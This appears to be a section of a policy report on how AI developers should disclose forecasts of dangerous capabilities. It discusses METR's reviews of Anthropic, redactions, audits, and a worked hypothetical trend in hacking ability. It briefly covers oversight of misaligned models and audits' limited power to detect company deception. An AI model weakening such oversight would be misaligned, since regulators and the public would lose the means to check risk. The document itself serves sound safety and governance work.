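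OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four biological tests. It described one test as close to saturation, and on the others the model matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not reached the company's high-risk level, without stating what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge about dangerous weapons, but gave no human scores for comparison.

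In one group of three simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had broken into two. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on this group, which is too vague to plot on a chart.

Some readers defended the companies' demanding thresholds. One argued that tests without long projects or continuous learning exaggerate what models can do in practice, so even a high score need not mean danger. That may be true, but the developers would have to make that argument in their own reports. OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. This informal forecast proved correct when OpenAI raised its official risk level for such weapons later in 2025, but it could not be scored because it gave no date or probability.

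More recent criticism concerns forecasts of AI research itself. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an unpublished supplement from Anthropic and on five passages missing from the public report, so readers without that material could not have repeated the review.

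A missing error bar can change the meaning of a sentence, as Anthropic's August report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

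Both versions are consistent with the same estimate, but only readers of the private one learn that the models might already have crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

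### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most complete outside check of a capability trend so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, including training compute and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

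METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's capability index. The last column here shows how each figure would change the date of reaching a threshold that was 24 months away at the earlier pace.

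| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times | 13 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 9 to 16 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 8 to 22 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |

The range across analyses extends beyond the confidence interval mostly toward slower progress. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure it found when it included all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

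Including unreleased models changed the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, the step that seemed the better description in September came from missing data points, and more careful analysis of the public scores would not have revealed the mistake.

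Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Forecasters would need that analysis most, because the measured pace covers only past progress.

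METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. METR's endorsement also carries some weight, because METR saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

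An endorsement is most useful when the hidden evidence clearly supports one conclusion. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might reach a different estimate.

A report without redactions is not necessarily better evidence. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, but it removed nothing. These reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team had seen the data behind such reports, so Anthropic had far more it could remove from the later team's work.

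British MPs have since tried to get the full assessment. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give it to a House of Commons committee. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

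His proposal resembles STREAM's arrangement for hazardous details, in which an independent body sees what the public cannot. Anthropic's stated concern, however, is competition. Parliamentary committees and regulators don't compete with Anthropic, so that concern is a weaker reason to withhold information from them than from the public.

### Single tests and trends

Most of these standards were designed for reporting the results of one model and give little guidance on reporting how results change from one model to the next.

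| Standard | Covers how the curve was fitted? | Includes a forecast? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No | Near-term predictions, by any method | The public, except for hazardous details |
| Checklist of Li and colleagues | Yes | No, but it covers validation of the fitted law | Readers of the research paper |
| EvalCards | No | No | The public |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | No | No | Depends on the tier |
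| EU code of practice | Only through the assumptions behind a forecast | Yes, for the next risk tier | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | No | No | The public, with some summaries for the state |

Suppose a developer publishes a complete STREAM report for each of five models and tells the AI Office that it expects to reach the next risk tier in late 2028. An outside researcher fits a curve to the five published scores and gets mid-2027. The developer may have used a different curve, left out a model, included unreleased ones or expected a chip shortage. It could have fully followed STREAM, the EU code and SB 53 without giving the researcher enough information to find out which of these explains the difference.

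## What a dangerous-capability scaling report should disclose

If developers published the twelve items in the table with each forecast, outsiders could usually find out why one analysis gives late 2028 and another mid-2027. The items are ranked by importance. The costs are rough estimates for a developer that already runs the tests and keeps its logs.

| Rank | What the developer publishes | What it exposes | Cost | Precedent |
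|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision the forecast will guide, the score that stands for the threshold, and when the developer chose that score | A threshold that moved after the results | A few hours, after a longer argument about the score | STREAM, EU code |
| 2 | The number of models and runs it tested and plotted, with a reason for each exclusion | Missing models, including unreleased ones | A few hours | CONSORT, GATHER |
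| 3 | Each model's raw scores, with the number of tasks and attempts | Smoothing, averaging and noise | An hour | STREAM, in part |
| 4 | The tools, prompts and computing budget for each model | A slope that comes from better testing | Days of retesting | STREAM |
| 5 | A dated forecast of the next model's score and of the crossing, with a date for scoring it | Forecasts adjusted afterwards | An hour per model | Preregistration; the scoring date is new |
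| 6 | A log of changes and redactions | Revised tasks and hidden evidence | An hour per change | EU code, for changes |
| 7 | The dates that rival curves give | A curve chosen for its answer | A day | Advice to NICE on survival curves |
| 8 | Intervals for the scores, the line and the next model | False precision | A day | STREAM, for scores only |
| 9 | A held-out test | A curve that fits well but predicts badly | A day | TRIPOD+AI, EPIFORGE |
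| 10 | The distance from the last data point to the forecast date | Dates far beyond the data | Minutes | EPIFORGE |
| 11 | The fitting method and code | Optimiser errors and undeclared choices | A day or two | Checklist of Li and colleagues |
| 12 | The unsmoothed plot beside the smoothed one | Lag and hidden jumps | Minutes | New |

Two of these proposals have no direct precedent. Existing standards call for researchers to describe how they smoothed their data, but not to print the raw points beside the smoothed ones. They also set no date for scoring a forecast.

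A threshold can be a pace of progress as well as a level of skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a doubled pace of AI progress as a warning sign if research done by AI plausibly explains much of it. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. A forecast for this kind of threshold must also state the normal pace, because an error in the normal pace matters as much as an error in the predicted one.

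Elicitation takes the most work to report. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe prompts, tools, sampling and limits on time and text, and their sample answer also includes the hours staff spent. Developers who report a trend should also retest at least two older models with the newest tools. If the older models gain as much as the newest one, the trend's slope holds and only its level changes.

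Developers who follow STREAM already provide part of the dated forecast. They say how much a model's performance might improve with better tools over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. For full marks, they also give a tentative date for reaching the next threshold.

### Why the first five come first

A forecast that lacks any of the first five items should carry no weight in a safety decision, because only the developer can supply them. Given the full scores, a competent reader can redraw the plot, fit alternative curves, calculate prediction intervals and run a held-out test within a few days, but can't work out the score of a model the developer never mentioned or tell whether the newest model had better tools than the rest. After the result comes out, nobody can prove what the developer had expected.

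The threshold ranks first because readers can't interpret a date without knowing what should happen on it. The log ranks sixth, but it becomes as important as the scores once a developer withholds or revises any of the first five items.

A report should put the data from individual runs before the intervals, because an interval's reliability depends on the data behind it. Outsiders could correct the Chinchilla interval only because they recovered the individual runs from charts. Some readers would put the intervals first, since busy officials may look only at the headline range.

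People trust weather forecasts without seeing the calculations because they have watched thousands of them succeed or fail. Some might therefore argue that a good track record matters more than disclosure, but forecasters of frontier AI are many years away from a comparable record. If they build one, their past scores should become the first item on the list of disclosures.

If a forecast is given no weight, the safe default is to plan as though the next model could cross the threshold, as OpenAI did when its models' hacking scores jumped in 2025. Planning this way is expensive, so a developer who thinks the danger is remote has a reason to publish the evidence.

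### A completed example

In December 2026, a hypothetical developer that has produced a model every four months has just tested the hacking ability of its eighth. The models' 50% time horizons match the eight-model trend used earlier for prediction intervals. The fitted line is now at 2 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches the 32-hour threshold in 16 months.

| Model | Time horizon | Distance from the line (doublings) |
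|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 minutes | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 minutes | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 minutes | +0.4 |
| 4 | 9.2 minutes | +0.3 |
| 5 | 18 minutes | +0.3 |
| 6 | 18 minutes | −0.7 |
| 7 | 45 minutes | −0.4 |
| 8 | 2 hours 50 minutes | +0.5 |

The developer's disclosure fits on about two pages.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Finish safeguards against automated network attacks before any model reaches 32 hours. Chosen in June 2026, before model 8 existed. |
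| Models and runs | Ten tested, eight plotted. Excluded: a small model for phones, and one that had seen the answers. Model 8 is unreleased. |
| Raw scores | 120 tasks, five attempts at each. Passes for every task in the attached file. |
| Elicitation | The same tools and token limit for every model. Better tools raised model 8 to 4 hours and lifted two older models by the same factor, about 1.4. |
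| Dated forecast | Model 9, due in April 2027, will reach 4 hours (80% interval 2.1 to 7.5). Crossing in April 2028. The developer will score the model 9 forecast on 31 May 2027. |
| Changes and redactions | Replaced eight tasks in March 2026 and retested all earlier models. Withheld the task texts, which a government institute has seen. |
| Rival curves | 8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last; 30 months if each takes 10% more. |
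| 95% intervals | Model 8: 1.7 to 4.6 hours. Line today: 1.2 to 3.5 hours. Model 9: 1.4 to 12 hours. |
| Held-out test | A line fitted to models 1 to 5 missed the next three by 0.8 doublings on average. Assuming no progress missed by 1.5. |
| Distance | 16 months beyond 28 months of data. |
| Method and code | Least squares on base-2 logarithms. Code attached. |
| Smoothing | None in the forecast. A line through three-model averages gives 22 months. |

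Several entries would change a reader's forecast. Someone who saw only the seven released models would have forecast a crossing in 19 months instead of 16. The smoothed chart would have been more misleading because it puts the crossing six months too late and looks more reliable. Its points typically lie 0.2 doublings from their trend line, compared with 0.5 for the raw scores.

In the held-out test, the accelerating curve was fitted to the first five models and overestimated the next three by 2.1 doublings on average. The slowing curve missed by 0.7, slightly less than the straight line. The accelerating curve's larger error is evidence against steady acceleration since the first model, but three results can't rule out an acceleration that began with model 8.

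### From 16 months to a planning date

All these forecasts are based on scores obtained with the standard tools. An attacker may have better tools, so the developer also calculates each date with every score multiplied by 1.4, or half a doubling.

| Assumption | Standard tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace, early edge of the 95% prediction band | 9 months | 7 months |
| Steady pace, central date | 16 months | 14 months |
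| Steady pace, late edge | 25 months | 23 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, central date | 8 months | 7 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer, central date | 30 months | 26 months |

The developer should calculate two dates with the better tools and plan on the earlier one. The first is the early end of the steady trend's forecast range, and the second is the central estimate from the fastest curve the developer cannot rule out. Here both dates are in July 2027, seven months away. Using the early end of the accelerating curve's range would mean planning for both an unusually strong model and an acceleration, even though the accelerating curve did badly in the held-out test.

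Model 10 is due in August 2027, so the safeguards have to be ready before the developer uses it, even internally. Model 9 is less likely to cross the threshold, with a chance below 1% at a steady pace and about 5% on the accelerating curve, but 5% is high enough to justify testing the model during training.

The seven months still depend on 32 hours being the right threshold. If a 16-hour horizon is enough for a serious attack, the planning date moves to April 2027 and model 9 becomes the one to prepare for. The chart's error bars would not show this, which is another reason to put the threshold first.

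Drug regulators already build a safety margin into extrapolated dates. A manufacturer may want to sell a drug with a 24-month shelf life but have only 12 months of data on how it breaks down. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) describes how to justify the longer shelf life. The manufacturer fits a line to the data and finds when the line's 95% confidence limit first reaches the permitted level. The shelf life should be no longer than that, even though the line itself reaches the level later.

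This method gives 12 months instead of 16 when applied to the hacking trend with standard tools. The prediction band gives 9 months and is the better basis for planning, because one unusually strong model is enough to cause harm.

The FDA guidance also limits how far manufacturers can extrapolate. Even with a good statistical analysis and supporting evidence, the shelf life can be at most twice as long as the period the data cover, and no more than 12 months beyond it. Without an analysis, the limits are one and a half times and six months. Both sets of limits are tighter if the drug changed significantly in tests under harsher conditions. According to the guidance, manufacturers can detect a poor fit only within the period the data cover, so they keep testing and check the extrapolated date when it arrives.

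EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* notes that a consolidated guideline has superseded this one. According to RAPS's *New ICH Q1 guideline is ‘one-stop shop’ for stability testing*, the draft of the new version still allows manufacturers with limited data to use limited extrapolation.

A cap would suit AI forecasts too, so that developers don't use a trend line, however well it fits, to rule out a dangerous capability more than a fixed distance ahead. Twelve months would probably be too long, since this developer's horizon doubles three times in that period. A cap of one or two doublings would make more sense. The developer should also state in advance what would overturn the forecast. If model 9 scores above 12 hours, the top of its 95% interval, the developer should stop assuming a steady trend and choose a new planning date.

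### Hazardous details

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help attackers. For most of the twelve items, this risk is small. A criminal could learn from a table of time horizons that newer models are better at hacking, but that is already well known. Task texts, successful prompts and methods of getting past safeguards are more dangerous to publish, and readers don't need them to check a scaling curve.

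Developers can share sensitive details with an independent body instead of publishing them, as STREAM allows, and preregistration can work the same way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes run a secure archive for plans too sensitive to publish. Independent experts would review each method before researchers collected any data. The institutes would also keep registries of results from all developers, so they could spot trends that no single company could see.

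Secrecy that depends on the result is harder to deal with, because the public trend can end just before the results that matter most. Developers can partly prevent this by deciding before each test which results they will publish. They can also set a time limit on secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing the details of specific model weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

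In a few cases, publishing the score is itself dangerous. If a model that anyone can download turns out to be far better than expected at designing pathogens, publishing that result would show attackers which model to get, and the developer can't recall the model. The public should not see the score until defences are in place. Until then, readers have to rely on whoever has seen it, and no form of disclosure removes that dependence.

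### Trade secrets

Developers also worry about competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. Anthropic has given METR staff employee-like access so that they can see such information and publish their conclusions.

A developer can often publish a capability curve without revealing the most sensitive details. It can plot scores against release dates instead of compute, or give each model's compute as a multiple of the first model's. Results for unreleased models are harder to disguise, because the scores themselves show rivals how far ahead the developer is. The developer could give those scores to a regulator or auditor immediately and publish them when the next model comes out.

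Every report should make public the threshold, the number of models tested, the central forecast, its range and the list of redactions. The public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, left out the central estimate that Brinsa described, a research speedup of just under 2. Publishing that number and its range would have shown readers how close the company was to its threshold, and would probably have revealed little about how it trains models.

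Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports, and aims to give a brief reason for each. Outside reviewers then judge whether the reasons are sound and whether the missing material affects any of their disagreements with the company. This is a good model for the redaction log, but a full outside review is compulsory only when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one, or when a report is heavily redacted and Anthropic has itself concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research. A company that wrongly believed its model was below the threshold could therefore avoid the review that might correct the mistake.

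Reviewers should also disclose how much control the company had over their report. Jurkovic and colleagues did this in a few sentences, adding that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions.

Independent audits are the best available answer to commercial secrecy, but they have limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today can check the scores on a scaling curve fairly well, but can't be certain that the company has declared every model. This is a serious gap because omitting models is one of the hardest distortions to detect.

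Money can also compromise an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want people who move between AI companies and audit firms to wait before starting the new job. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

### Delay

Companies that release models every few weeks should still have time for most of this list, because the threshold, exclusion rules and code stay the same from one model to the next. An update means adding a row of scores, rerunning the code and registering the next forecast. Developers already write far more than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger of misaligned models alone.

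The usual timetable for reports is a bigger problem. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, but a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months. The company partly compensates with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Forecasts need a similar trigger. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions fail. A capability forecast could expire as soon as a new model scored outside the forecast's prediction interval.

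Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can take months of experiments with people to measure how much a model helps someone cause harm, and by then newer models are out. They suggest using data from past experiments to predict that effect from benchmark scores, which are quick to collect. Researchers would then run new experiments as spot checks and whenever the prediction passed a set limit. This would save a lot of time, but it relies on another extrapolation, so it should come with the same disclosures.

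Thorough outside review cannot keep up with the fastest release schedules. Anthropic gives its reviewers 30 days, and METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing the company's pace. By the time a review appears, the company may have a stronger model. Outsiders can check the method and the previous forecast in advance, leaving only the newest score to examine. If the review still takes too long, the developer has to wait before using the model or accept that nobody outside has checked it.

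### Box-ticking

A developer could fill in all twelve items and still mislead people. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the expertise of the people who wrote the test questions instead of asking how the developer built the test. To find ambiguous wording, they had five people grade two real reports using a draft of the standard.

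Someone outside the team can test a capability forecast more strictly than most reports by running the published code on the published scores and checking whether it gives the same date. If the result differs by more than a few days, the disclosure is incomplete or wrong. They can then spend a few minutes removing the newest model or changing the curve to see whether the date changes a lot.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. This would discourage careless audits but not a bad choice of threshold. Security experts have to judge whether a 32-hour horizon is a good sign that a model can attack a hospital, and they may disagree even when the disclosure is complete.

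### Wide intervals as an excuse to wait

Honest error bars can be wide enough to make a forecast look useless. If a developer publishes a range of 7 to 26 months, critics may argue that the science is too uncertain to justify spending money on safeguards. The best defence is to fix the planning rule in advance. If the developer has already agreed to prepare for the earliest plausible date, a wider range brings that date forward, and the developer has to act sooner.

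The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their measurements. In the eight-model example, noise in the test accounts for about half of the variance around the trend line. If the developer removed that noise by adding more tasks, the early edge of the prediction band for standard tools would move from 9 months to about 11, giving the developer two more months to prepare.

Setting the planning date at the early end of the forecast interval tempts developers to publish intervals that are too narrow, because a narrower interval makes that date later. Scoring every forecast discourages this, but only slowly, since an overconfident forecaster can be lucky several times in a row. Until forecasters have a longer record, a regulator could set a minimum interval width based on all developers' past errors.

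Preparing for the earliest date every time would be expensive, and the danger would usually arrive later. Developers can reduce the cost by starting with measures that are cheap or slow to set up, such as designing monitoring and hiring security staff, and leaving the most expensive ones until the next score is available. Disclosing the range doesn't ensure that anyone will prepare for the earliest date, though, because an official who wants to wait can cite the late end instead.
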